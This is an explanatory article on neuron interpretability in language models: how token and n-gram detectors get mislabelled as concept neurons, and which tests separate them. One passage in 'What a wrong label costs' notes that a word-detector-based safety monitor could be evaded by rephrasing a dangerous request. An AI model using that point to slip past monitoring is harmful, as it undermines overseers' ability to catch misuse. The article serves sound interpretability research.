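# Token and n-gram detector neurons mistaken for concept neurons in language models

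## How a word detector can look like a concept detector

A language model contains hundreds of thousands of small units called neurons. Some appear to respond to a meaning (a person, a fact, an operation such as addition) in whatever words the text expresses it. A neuron is called a *concept neuron* when someone claims that it does this. Other neurons respond only to one word or a short run of words. The two kinds are easy to confuse because researchers looking for neurons for Paris usually show the model sentences containing the word "Paris", and a neuron for the word would respond to those sentences just as a neuron for the city would.

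### What a neuron computes

Before a language model processes text, a separate program splits it into *tokens*, entries in a fixed vocabulary that are each a word, part of a word or a symbol. The splits depend more on spelling and spacing than on meaning. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give the example of "Harvard", which is a single token after a space but becomes "Har" and "vard" without one. The space is part of the token, so " Paris" and "Paris" are different vocabulary entries.

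At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*. It starts out as a representation of the token itself. In every layer, attention then brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, the MLP, works on each position separately. Both add their results to the stream. A *neuron* is one unit of an MLP, and it turns the stream into a single number, its activation:

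$$a_i = \sigma\big(w_i \cdot \gamma(h) + b_i\big)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at that position, $\gamma$ rescales it, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the neuron's own learned weights and bias, and $\sigma$ lets large positive numbers through while it flattens negative ones towards zero. The neuron then adds $a_i v_i$ to the stream, where $v_i$ is a second learned list of numbers. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, call $w_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value: the activation measures how well the current state matches the key, and it sets how much of the value goes back into the stream. (Many newer models compute $a_i$ as a product of two such terms. Nothing below depends on this.)

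Since $h$ carries the current token's identity and everything attention has brought in, $w_i$ can match that identity and little else. The result is a *token detector*, a neuron active almost only when the current token is one of a particular few. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports many of these, most of which respond to variants of one word, such as its capitalised and lower-case forms. An *n-gram detector* is active almost only at the end of particular short token sequences, such as "social security".

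### How studies pick out concept neurons

To read a concept from neurons, *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) separates the inputs a researcher shows the model from the arithmetic that turns the resulting activations into one statement per neuron. The inputs usually form a *contrast set*, one group of texts with the concept and one without. Because a neuron has a separate activation at every token, the researcher must also choose a *read position*, the token at which to record the activation. A score then measures each neuron's *selectivity*, or how much more strongly it responds to one group than to the other, and the researcher labels the highest-scoring neurons as concept neurons.

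Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, list several scores in use. One common choice is average precision. Sort all the inputs by the neuron's activation, highest first, and go down the list. At each input that has the concept, note what fraction of the inputs so far have it. Average precision is the mean of those fractions:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k\,:\,\text{input } k \text{ has the concept}} \frac{\text{inputs with the concept among the top } k}{k}$$

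where $P$ is the number of inputs with the concept. If there are three of them and they land in places 1, 2 and 4, the score is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or about 0.92. A score of 1 means that every input with the concept ranks above every input without it.

The other common choice is the standardised difference of means, Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s_p}, \qquad s_p^2 = q\,s_1^2 + (1-q)\,s_2^2, \qquad q = \frac{n_1-1}{n_1+n_2-2}$$

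The numerator is the gap between the neuron's average activations on the two groups. The denominator pools the two groups' standard deviations, $s_1$ and $s_2$. The share $q$ depends on the group sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, gives the larger group more weight, and is one half when the groups are equal. By the usual convention, which *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) sets out, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) require an absolute value above 0.8 for their personality neurons. They also apply a cut-off to the raw size of the difference, because they found that effect size alone can select too many units. For "safety neurons", which respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) uses a threshold of 1.0.

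Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, follow the recipe closely. Their inputs are the 60 statements of the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard personality questionnaire. Each statement belongs to one of five domains, such as Extraversion or Agreeableness, and the prompt asks the model to answer with exactly one domain name. They record every MLP unit's value just before $\sigma$ at the prompt's last token, then rank the units for each domain by average precision, with that domain's statements as positives and all the others as negatives. Random ordering would score about 0.25. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each domain's top 1,000 units cluster in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19.

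None of this suggests that those units are token detectors, and the design rules out the simplest version of the mistake. The template ends in the same words for all sixty statements, so a neuron that responded only to the current token would have the same value for each one.

Other read positions make it easier to mistake a token detector for a concept detector. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020), the source of Harada and Hamada's score, recorded each unit's highest activation anywhere in the sentence. This maximum preserves a token detector's single spike wherever the word appears. The paper used two kinds of contrast set. In 1,344 "sense" sets, the positive sentences contain a keyword in one dictionary meaning and the negatives lack the keyword. In 297 "homograph" sets, the negatives contain the same keyword in another meaning ("note" as a reminder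 against "note" in music). In RoBERTa-large, almost every sense concept had a unit with an average precision above 0.90, while the homograph scores varied widely and many of those concepts went undetected.

Suau and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater difficulty of telling two meanings of a word apart, which must be part of the reason. But a plain keyword detector would also score close to 1 on the sense sets and near chance on the homograph sets, so the same gap would appear if many of the "experts" for senses were word detectors. The scores alone cannot distinguish these two explanations. *ExpertLens* (2025), which later applied the method to everyday concepts such as "dog", gives the method's ability to separate "apple" the fruit from "apple" the company as one reason for using it. This is evidence about concepts with homograph negatives, and it does not carry over to concepts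 whose negatives simply lack the word.

### An invented example: two neurons for Paris

In an invented example, a researcher writes ten sentences that name Paris ("She flew to Paris") and ten that name other cities ("She flew to Madrid"), and reads activations at the last token of the city's name. Neuron A fires on the token " Paris", while neuron B responds to the city itself. Neuron A averages 4.0 on the Paris sentences and 0.1 on the others, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.3. Neuron B averages 3.6 and 0.3, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.6.

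Both neurons separate the two groups perfectly, so both have an average precision of 1. Cohen's $d$ is 13 for A and 5.5 for B, so the word detector, A, ranks first. The numbers are made up, but we should expect this ordering. A responds to the same word in all ten sentences, while B's input depends on how closely each sentence relates to the city, so A's activation will tend to vary less.

Testing on fresh sentences removes neurons that passed the first test by luck. A random ordering puts ten positives above ten negatives once in 184,756 tries, and Llama-3-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so two or three could pass by accident. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that the selectivity of a real model's best single neurons for a concept, on a scale much like Cohen's $d$, fell from about 6 on the sentences used to choose them to about 2 on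 new ones. But fresh sentences don't rule out neuron A as long as they too contain the token " Paris".

An input helps distinguish the neurons if it uses the word without referring to the city, or refers to the city without using the word. The table gives the two neurons' activations at the last token of the words in bold.

| Input | Test | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| She flew to **Paris** | none (original set) | 4.0 | 3.6 |
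| She flew to **Madrid** | none (original set) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| She flew to **the French capital** | paraphrase | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| She flew to **Париж** | synonym | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| the hotel heiress **Paris** Hilton | same-word | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| She flew to **Paris**, cut into " Par" and "is" | retokenisation | 0.0 | 2.9 |

Each of the last four rows separates A from B. Together they test whether the concept activates a neuron without the word, and whether the word activates it without the concept. In the classifier terms that Gurnee and colleagues use, a neuron that doesn't activate on "the French capital" has poor recall for the city, and one that activates on the heiress has poor precision.

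Both questions are needed. A neuron that responds to anything French would fire on both " Paris" and "the French capital", so it would pass the paraphrase test. It would also pass the original selection if none of the ten other cities were French. Adding Marseille to the negatives would rule it out. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same difficulty with politicians. A neuron for political content in general passes if the negatives are names of non-politicians, and a neuron for people in general passes if the negatives are random tokens.

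### What each test changes

A *paraphrase test* rewords the input but keeps its meaning. It can expose a word detector only if the rewording removes the word that the neuron detects. Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that respond both to the sound of an emotion and to its description in text. They wrote five descriptions for each label so as not to depend on one surface form (the particular words, spelling and tokens that express a meaning). But two of their descriptions for anger are "The speaker feels angry." and "This is an angry voice.", and a detector for " angry" would respond to both. Requiring the neurons to respond to recordings of angry speech as well gave better protection, because the label word need not occur in those recordings.

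A *synonym test* swaps the key word or name for another with the same meaning or referent, such as an alias or a translation. Wu and colleagues ran one on neurons that respond most strongly to numbers around some preferred size. To check whether these neurons were just detecting digit tokens, they compared each neuron's responses to numbers written as digits ("17") and as words ("seventeen"). In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the two response curves correlated at 0.59 to 0.70, against 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. The response pattern therefore partly survives the change of spelling, though less so in the Qwen models. Real neurons often give partial results like this, unlike neuron B in the table.

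The *same-word test* keeps the word and changes its meaning or role. The context that fixes the meaning has to come before the position where the neuron is read, which is why the table describes the heiress before naming her. A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so if a text opens with "Paris Hilton", even a perfect neuron for the city might fire on "Paris", because the model has not yet reached "Hilton". Reading at " Hilton" instead would be worse. Neuron A does not detect that token, so it would not fire and would wrongly seem to pass the test. Wilam builds a version of this test into the score by subtracting a neuron's average response to the same token in other roles.

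*Retokenisation* splits the same string into different tokens from the same vocabulary. Neuron A stops firing because its token is gone, although a human reader would notice no change. A neuron that still fires has passed a fairly strict test, but one that stops firing is harder to interpret because the model may have failed to recombine the unusual tokens. In that case, even a neuron for the city would not fire.

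*Token injection* works in the opposite direction, by inserting the tokens that most strongly activate the suspected detector into text that lacks the concept and checking whether it fires. This is a weak test for Paris, because a stray " Paris" in a recipe still names the city and neuron B might reasonably respond. Injection works better for concepts that a single word cannot create, such as argument, since a shopping list with "therefore" added is still not an argument.

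Even if a neuron passes every test, it may respond differently to inputs that nobody tried. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound words but not to their halves in other combinations, and found many that did this almost perfectly. On a much larger body of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. A neuron that detects " Paris", "French capital" and fifty other specific phrases would pass a short paraphrase test without representing the city.

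### When the neuron follows the answer

A neuron can also be mistaken for a concept detector when it promotes a word that has not appeared yet, which is called the *answer-token confound*. Suppose a neuron is active at the end of "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of". It may represent the city, or it may only make the next token, " Paris", more likely. Two other prompts can separate these explanations. "Tourists in the French capital often" refers to the city but has a different next word, and "The heiress Ms Hilton's first name is" has " Paris" as the next word but does not refer to the city. A neuron that is inactive at the end of the first prompt and active at the end of the second is tracking the upcoming word rather than the city.

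Any study that asks a model to name the concept and reads activations at the last token before the reply can mistake neurons that promote the answer word for concept neurons. Harada and Hamada's prompt has this problem because, whenever the model is about to classify a statement correctly, the next word is the name of the statement's domain. When they forced large groups of the selected neurons (the top 30 per cent) to extreme values, the domain name that the model produced often shifted in the intended direction. This does not settle the matter, because neurons that merely promote the word "Extraversion" would have that effect too. However, many of the selected neurons are in layers 6 to 11 of 32, which seems early for choosing an output word. A prompt that assigned the five domains to the letters A to E in a new order for each statement would help considerably in distinguishing the two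 explanations, but the study used one template throughout.

### What a wrong label costs

Someone who used neuron A to monitor a model for discussion of the city of Paris would get an alarm for text about Paris Hilton and none for text that calls the city "the French capital". Such errors are a nuisance when the topic is harmless, but if the neuron supposedly detects dangerous requests, anyone could get past the monitor by rephrasing the request.

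Mistaking a word detector for a concept detector matters more when researchers use the selected neurons to edit the model, because the selection then determines what changes. Zheng and colleagues shift the activations of their personality neurons while the model is running, and *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* selects safety neurons as part of a method for editing a model's weights. If one of these neurons were really a detector for the token " bomb", an edit through it would miss "explosive device" and affect questions about bath bombs. *Ablation*, which replaces a neuron's activation with zero or another fixed value and looks for changes in the output, would probably not reveal the error. For example, ablating neuron A would probably hurt the model's predictions about Paris in any text that uses the name, which would seem to confirm that the neuron detects the concept.

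There is some direct evidence that the confusion does harm in practice. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied neurons that respond to a word form such as "bank" whether the text is about lenders or rivers. Filtering out the influence of the word form made edits to a model's stored knowledge more selective (p = 0.002).

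## How many neurons detect single tokens and short phrases

Before running further tests on a neuron that has fired on every sentence about Paris, it helps to know how common word detectors are in the model. The most detailed evidence comes from three older families of language models: OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), Meta's OPT (2022) and EleutherAI's Pythia (2023). Their neurons also follow a simpler formula than those in most newer models, so the numbers are only a rough guide to current models.

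### Token detectors in OPT

*Neurons in Large Language Models* has the broadest count, covering OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In OPT, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which turns every negative number into exactly zero, so researchers can tell whether a neuron is active at each position without choosing a threshold. The researchers ran more than 5 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, mathematics, forum posts and code through the models and recorded which tokens activated each neuron.

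Their criterion has two conditions. First, between one and five tokens must account for at least 95 per cent of the neuron's activations. Second, the tokens it detects must together make up at least 95 per cent of its activations, and a token counts as detected only if the neuron is active at least 95 per cent of the times the token appears. Suppose a neuron is active 1,000 times, 970 of them on " weather". That satisfies the first condition. But if " weather" occurs 2,000 times in the text, the neuron is inactive on more than half of those occurrences, so the context must matter too and the neuron is not a token detector.

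By this standard OPT-66B has 5,351 token detectors among about 2.4 million MLP neurons, or roughly 1 in 440. That ratio understates the risk of mistaking one for a concept neuron, because researchers don't pick candidates at random. The detectors cover more than 10,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. So if every positive sentence in a contrast set contains the same token, the chance that the model has a strict detector for it is somewhere around one in five, and a selectivity score will rank that detector at or near the top. The real risk is probably higher, because a neuron that responds to a word 90 per cent of the time fails the criterion but would still score very well on a contrast set of twenty sentences.

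Larger OPT models have more token detectors. The analysis covers the first half of each network, where neurons are far more specialised than in the second half. In some layers of OPT-66B, more than 70 per cent of neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of text, and many of the others respond to only a few distinct tokens. In the smaller models, the number of detectors rises over the early layers and then falls, while models with 13 billion or more parameters have many in the first layer. The detectors in each layer of OPT-66B cover at most about 1,500 tokens, mostly ones that earlier layers do not cover. A detector for a given word could therefore be in any of the first 32 layers, and a neuron's position a few layers up is no evidence that it detects anything more abstract than words.

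Architecture matters as well as model size. The 350-million-parameter OPT model has no dead neurons and shows none of this specialisation, apparently because it rescales the residual stream after each block instead of before it. If such a small design choice can remove the pattern, we can't assume that the one-in-five figure holds for other model families.

The 2023 version of the paper also applies the criterion to sequences of three tokens and allows up to 50 sequences per neuron. Larger models again have more of these detectors, and the number of three-token sequences they cover jumps at 30 billion parameters.

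### What a token detector adds to the stream

A neuron's output also offers a way to guess its role. Multiply its output vector $v_i$ by the vector $u_t$ that the model uses at the end to score token $t$ as the next token:

$$s_t = u_t \cdot v_i$$

If $s_t$ is positive, the neuron makes $t$ more likely when it is active, and if it is negative, less likely (this ignores whatever later layers do with the output). *Neurons in Large Language Models* gives these examples from OPT-66B:

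| Layer | Tokens detected | Made more likely | Made less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "title", "titles", "Title" | "holder", "holders", "sponsor" | "title", "titles" |
| 5 | "weather", "Weather" | "patterns", "conditions" | "weather", "Weather" |
| 10 | "school", "schools", "schooling" | "girl", "boy", "district" | "school", "schools" |

The last column shows, surprisingly, that the outputs of over 80 per cent of the token detectors point away from the tokens that activate them. The residual stream must end as a prediction of the next token, and a word such as "weather" rarely follows itself, so it makes sense that the detectors help remove information about the current token.

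The layer 5 neuron promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which are words that follow "weather" in ordinary text, just as "girl", "boy" and "district" follow "school". A plain token detector would produce a list of related words like this, so a researcher who suspects that the neuron represents the weather could easily mistake the middle column for confirmation.

Another neuron in layer 10 detects "he", "him" and "himself", capitalized or not. It meets the strict criterion for a token detector, but swapping "he" for "him" would not reveal this, because the neuron responds to both. A synonym test needs replacements different enough from the original word to fall outside a group like this.

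### Word neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found word detectors while studying whether models that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same neurons. They ran 100 million tokens through five such copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, and found each neuron's most correlated partner in every other copy. They then subtracted the best correlation that random mixtures of neurons could achieve, and counted a neuron as universal if the average difference was above 0.5. About 1.3 per cent of neurons qualified in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and about 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. The paper's "1-5%" refers to this share of universal neurons, not the share of word detectors.

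Among the universal neurons, however, the most common family consisted of *unigram neurons*, which are active more or less only when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Most were in the first two layers, and a word often had several near-identical neurons. To sort neurons into families, the team wrote several hundred automatic tests, each of which labels every token yes or no (for instance, "is this token a form of 'on'?"). The score is the share of the neuron's variance that the label explains:

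$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is the label, $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens with the label "yes", and $\sigma^2$ now stands for variance. A score of 1 means the label predicts the activation perfectly.

This score doesn't depend on exact zeros, which matters for GPT-2, whose activation function rarely produces them. But it does depend on how common the word is. For example, a hypothetical neuron might average 4.0 on its word (standard deviation 0.3) and 0 on everything else (standard deviation 0.1). Its score would be 0.94 if the word were one token in 100, 0.61 if it were one in 1,000, and 0.14 if it were one in 10,000. The score falls because the small fluctuations on all the other tokens add up, even though the neuron separates its word from the rest equally well each time. A fixed cut-off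 on this score would therefore miss many detectors for rare words, which include most names.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that an automatic test is much easier to write for a token than for a topic, so their search was also likely to overstate how common unigram neurons are. It still found many neurons that follow topics, including separate ones for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America.

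A common word usually has four tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, such as " on", " On", "on" and "On", because it can begin with a capital or not and can follow a space or not. Rarer words may have fewer, since the vocabulary includes only frequent strings. Some unigram neurons respond to all four tokens. Others respond to only some of them, for example when the letters form a whole word but not when they are in the middle of a longer one.

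A neuron that responds to all four versions treats different vocabulary entries as the same word, so it would pass a test that changed only capitals and spaces. It still detects only spelling, and it would fail the same-word and paraphrase tests. The model has probably learned similar starting representations for the four tokens, which would let one set of input weights match them all without using context.

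Neurons that detect the current token may seem redundant, because the residual stream starts out with exactly that information. Gurnee and colleagues gave this redundancy as the likely reason they failed to find small sets of neurons for prefixes and suffixes in their earlier work on Pythia. The GPT-2 paper proposes that unigram neurons add details about a word that don't fit in the starting representation. They could also remove information about the current token, as the OPT detectors do.

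GPT-2 also has neurons that respond to the previous token, mostly in layers 4 to 6. One is active roughly whenever the previous token contains a comma. Reading every activation at the same word does not rule out these neurons, because a neuron that detects the preceding word can still separate the two groups.

### How neurons share phrases

Phrases are a harder case for a model because there are so many of them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, and the smallest Pythia model has about 12,000 neurons. The compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia show how a model might cope. To separate "social security" from phrases such as "social media" and "national security", a neuron must combine information from both positions. (In Pythia this rules out the first layer, where the MLP sees only the current token.)

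Each of these neurons responds to many unrelated phrases, but several together can identify a single phrase. The team added the activations of three neurons from one layer that all respond to "social security". The sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed, even though each neuron alone was sometimes more active on unrelated phrases.

As a simplified example, suppose each of the three neurons responds to a random 1% of phrases. Then only about one phrase in a million will activate all three by chance. "Social security" might give activations of 2, 2 and 2, while another phrase gives 5, 0 and 0. The first neuron responds more strongly to the other phrase, but "social security" has the higher sum, 6 against 5. Summing activations works especially well for phrases because only one two-token phrase can end at each position, so the signals of two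 phrases never add together.

The researchers added the neurons' activations together themselves, and it is an inference that later layers combine them in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues offer some indirect support for this inference. An idealised model that packs many phrases into few neurons needs large input weights and strongly negative biases, and Pythia's early layers have both to a much greater degree than its later ones. They suggest that assembling words and phrases from separate tokens is one of the early layers' main functions.

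Ablation is also harder to interpret when several neurons share the signal for a phrase. Ablating one of them removes only part of that signal, so a weak effect on the output is weak evidence about whether the neuron helped detect the phrase.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

The most common way to interpret a neuron is to look at the passages that activate it most, which can be misleading. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model responds to "prime factors", "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant") and many other unrelated strings. Yet in 16 of its top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens of training text, it is active on the "he" of German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as *Schönheit* (beauty). A researcher who saw only these examples might well conclude that the neuron represents beauty in German. Twenty examples out of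 10 billion tokens are one position in 500 million, and a neuron may behave differently at that extreme than it does the rest of the time. Gurnee and colleagues recommend computing the neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary as a slightly more robust check. This would reveal a neuron that detects a single token, but not one that detects a phrase.

The concept a neuron appears to detect can change with the choice of text, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed for an older model, BERT, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs in Quora questions, historical events with dates in Wikipedia passages, and characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie in novels. Each list looks like clear evidence for a different concept. The neurons that the team examined averaged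 2.5 distinct patterns each over four collections of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured how easily people find such patterns. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top examples for neurons. For random sentences, they agreed on a pattern in only 4 of 29 sets. For the top examples of a random direction, which is an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons, they agreed in 27 of 33. Top examples therefore do tend to have something in common, but this is just as true for random directions, which we have no reason to expect to mean anything. The researchers attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be similar.

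The "neurons" in the BERT study are the 768 coordinates of the model's final state at a marker placed before each sentence, not MLP units. That state is part of the residual stream, and there is less reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to have a meaning than a single MLP neuron. The percentages may well be different for MLP neurons, but the warning about top examples still applies, as Pythia's neuron 111 shows.

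One relationship did hold across text collections, between a neuron's activation and the frequency of individual words. The team sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. By chance this would happen 1.7 per cent of the time in one collection and almost never in all four. It happened in all four for 1.9 per cent of the pairs of neuron and word. Because the test used words as stand-ins for concepts, it could not have found anything more abstract. But the result means that agreement between datasets is poor evidence against a word detector, since the top examples for a "Paris" detector will contain "Paris" in news, novels and travel guides alike.

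The same problem weakens an argument in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies neurons that promote one particular next token. The paper suggests that these neurons may escape the BERT illusion because they should behave consistently in any context, and because their top examples came from at least two different kinds of text. This is plausible, but the neurons would be consistent because they follow a token, so their consistency isn't evidence that they follow a concept.

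### Neurons tied to the next word

Neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, is a well-studied example of a neuron whose activation tracks the upcoming token. Given a prompt about picking an apple that stops just before the article, the model predicts " an" with a probability of 64 per cent. When "lemon" replaces "apple", the model gives " a" a higher probability than " an". Copying this one neuron's activation from the apple run into the lemon run moves the prediction halfway back towards " an", and copying the whole MLP layer moves it no further. In about 10 million tokens of mixed text, " an" is the model's top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rises, and always is at the highest values.

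A study could easily mistake this neuron for a concept neuron. Suppose the positive prompts describe an engineer, an architect and an accountant, the negatives describe a nurse, a baker and a driver, and each prompt ends with "works as". Neuron 892 would separate the two groups and look like a neuron for office jobs. Controlling for the current token wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the last token is the same in every prompt. Adding a lawyer to the positives would reveal it, because "lawyer" takes "a" rather than "an".

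Some of these neurons promote more than one word. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 of the same model promotes both " though" and " however", which makes it look more like a concept neuron. But it may only be tracking two words that can fill the same positions in a sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues found that in all five copies of GPT-2 medium they studied, neurons that make a set of tokens more likely become steadily more common after the halfway point. Near the very end, neurons that make a set of tokens less likely become more common instead. Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern. Activations alone can be misleading about neurons that make tokens less likely. One such neuron in GPT-2 medium lowers the probability of years such as "1970", yet it is active far more often when the next token really is a year, so someone who looked only at its activations would conclude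 that it predicts years.

Word detectors are common in the early layers of these models, where many neurons are for the word just read, and in the late layers, where many are for the word about to come. The middle layers are a better place to look for concept neurons. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, for example, a neuron in layer 6 is active on "return" only when the surrounding code is in the programming language Go. It passes a same-word test because it distinguishes Go from the many other languages that use "return" as a keyword.

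### Gated neurons in newer models

Most newer language models use gated neurons. Each one has two sets of input weights, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and multiplies the results:

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}\big(g_i \cdot \gamma(h)\big)\,\big(u_i \cdot \gamma(h)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The activation is about −4.3 if the two products are 3 and −1.5, and about −0.3 if they are −3 and 2. A neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, and it can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

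The OPT criterion doesn't work here because almost every neuron would count as active on almost every token. A replacement needs a threshold, which would affect the resulting count, and it needs to treat large positive and large negative activations separately, since a neuron may detect one word with each sign. The variance score from the GPT-2 work needs no threshold and handles negative values, but it is still biased against rare words. If a neuron drops to −4 on " Paris" and stays near zero elsewhere, average precision would rate it as one of the worst candidates for Paris, because the Paris sentences would rank last. The absolute value of Cohen's $d$ would identify it.

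In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced which neurons produce an answer in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with gated neurons. They did not measure what share of neurons detect words. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they grouped 23 influential neurons by role, with the help of automatically generated descriptions. The group for "capital" includes a neuron in layer 3 that is specific to English and one in layer 4 that works in several languages. The group for "state" includes an English-specific neuron in layer 0 and a multilingual one in layer 2. This suggests that word-bound neurons persist in gated designs, since a neuron that responds to "capital" only in English is at least partly detecting the word.

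A neuron in layer 23 looks more abstract. It is described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals, and changing its activation alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions about them. The correct answers are different cities, so the neuron can't work by promoting one answer word. But the questions all follow the same style and ask for a "capital". Rewording them to ask for the seat of the state government would show whether the neuron depends on that word.

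## The same text cut into different tokens

Retokenisation changes the input less than any other test of a suspected concept neuron, because every character stays in place. Suppose a vocabulary contains the tokens " probable", " prob" and "able". The tokeniser follows fixed rules and always returns " probable", but a researcher can bypass it and give the model " prob" followed by "able". Although both versions spell the same text, the model now starts from two vectors instead of one, and neither is the vector for " probable".

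Ordinary text contains rough equivalents, such as a misspelled name, or "for" in a program, which is a different token when it is indented. These are less clean tests because the characters change too.

### Drawing a random split

Nine characters can be cut in 256 ways, but a split is usable only if every piece is in the vocabulary. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) take each standard token separately and, with a fixed probability called the resegmentation rate, replace it with a random split into shorter vocabulary entries. Their method for drawing the split comes from *Broken Tokens?* by Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) and gives every valid split of a token the same chance.

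The method works by counting. Let $N(i)$ be the number of ways to finish the split from character $i$ to the end of the token, which has $n$ characters:

$$N(n) = 1, \qquad N(i) = \sum_{j>i\,:\,s_{i:j}\in V} N(j)$$

Here $s_{i:j}$ is the piece from character $i$ up to character $j$, and $V$ is the vocabulary without the original token, since the aim is to split it. The sampler starts at $i = 0$, chooses the next piece $s_{i:j}$ with probability $N(j)/N(i)$, moves to $j$ and repeats. The intermediate counts cancel when these probabilities are multiplied, so every complete split has probability $1/N(0)$.

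For example, suppose " probable" can be built only from the pieces " prob", " pro", "b", "ba", "able", "a" and "ble". Two splits begin with " prob" and three begin with " pro", so the procedure picks " prob" with probability 2/5. It then picks "able" with probability 1/2, so " prob" + "able" has probability 1/5, the same as each of the other four splits. If the procedure instead chose equally among the available pieces at each step, " prob" + "able" would have probability 1/4 and " pro" + "b" + "able" only 1/8.

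This procedure splits tokens but keeps every existing boundary between them. If "Harvard" is normally "Har" + "vard", the procedure can produce "H" + "ar" + "vard" but not "Harv" + "ard", so "vard" may remain as a token and still activate a neuron that detects it. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses a more general method, which treats the positions between characters as points and links two points wherever the text between them is a vocabulary entry. Each path from the start of the text to the end is then a valid tokenisation. As the paper's title indicates, models handle unusual splits better in some languages than in others, so English results may not hold for other languages.

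### What a split changes inside the model

Jain and colleagues measured the effect on OLMo-2-7B, an open model with saved copies from many stages of its training. They used prompts from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, with a resegmentation rate of 0.5, so that the procedure reconsidered about half of the tokens. For each retokenised version $\mu$ of a prompt, they took the hidden state (the residual stream) at the prompt's last token in layer $\ell$ and subtracted the state that the standard tokens produce:

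$$x_\ell^{\mu} = h_\ell^{\mu} - h_\ell^{0}$$

They summarised these displacements with two numbers:

$$m_\ell = \Big\|\frac{1}{S}\sum_{\mu=1}^{S} x_\ell^{\mu}\Big\|, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_\ell = \frac{1}{(D-1)S}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sum_{\mu=1}^{S}\big(x_{\ell,i}^{\mu}-\langle x_{\ell,i}\rangle\big)^2$$

$S$ is the number of retokenised versions, $D$ is the number of coordinates in the state, and $\langle x_{\ell,i}\rangle$ is the average displacement in coordinate $i$. The first number, the mean displacement, is the length of the shift shared by all the versions. The second, the variance, measures how widely the versions scatter around that shift. If two versions moved a two-coordinate state by (3, 1) and (3, −1), the mean displacement would be 3 and the variance 1.

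For comparison, they repeated the measurement with typos, again at a rate of 0.5. They doubled letters or replaced them with letters from neighbouring keys, then tokenised the altered text in the standard way.

Both the mean displacement and the variance fell substantially during training, but neither reached zero. The model was therefore learning to treat different splits of a text as nearly the same input, without being trained to do so. In the final layer, however, the mean displacement grew. It grew for typos too, so the growth is not specific to retokenisation. The paper's "final layer" differs from the one before it only by a rescaling step, so the growth may come from the rescaling. It doesn't affect the neurons, because no MLP takes the rescaled state as input.

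These results say less about any particular neuron than they might seem to. Before its activation function, a neuron's value changes by

$$w_i \cdot \big(\gamma(h^{\mu}) - \gamma(h^{0})\big)$$

so a small displacement along $w_i$ can switch the neuron off, while a large one at right angles to $w_i$ has no effect. The read position matters as well. The last token of a programming problem is usually far from most of the split words, so the experiment measured how much of the difference was left by the end of the prompt. It did not measure whether the model had recognised "probable" by the time it reached "able".

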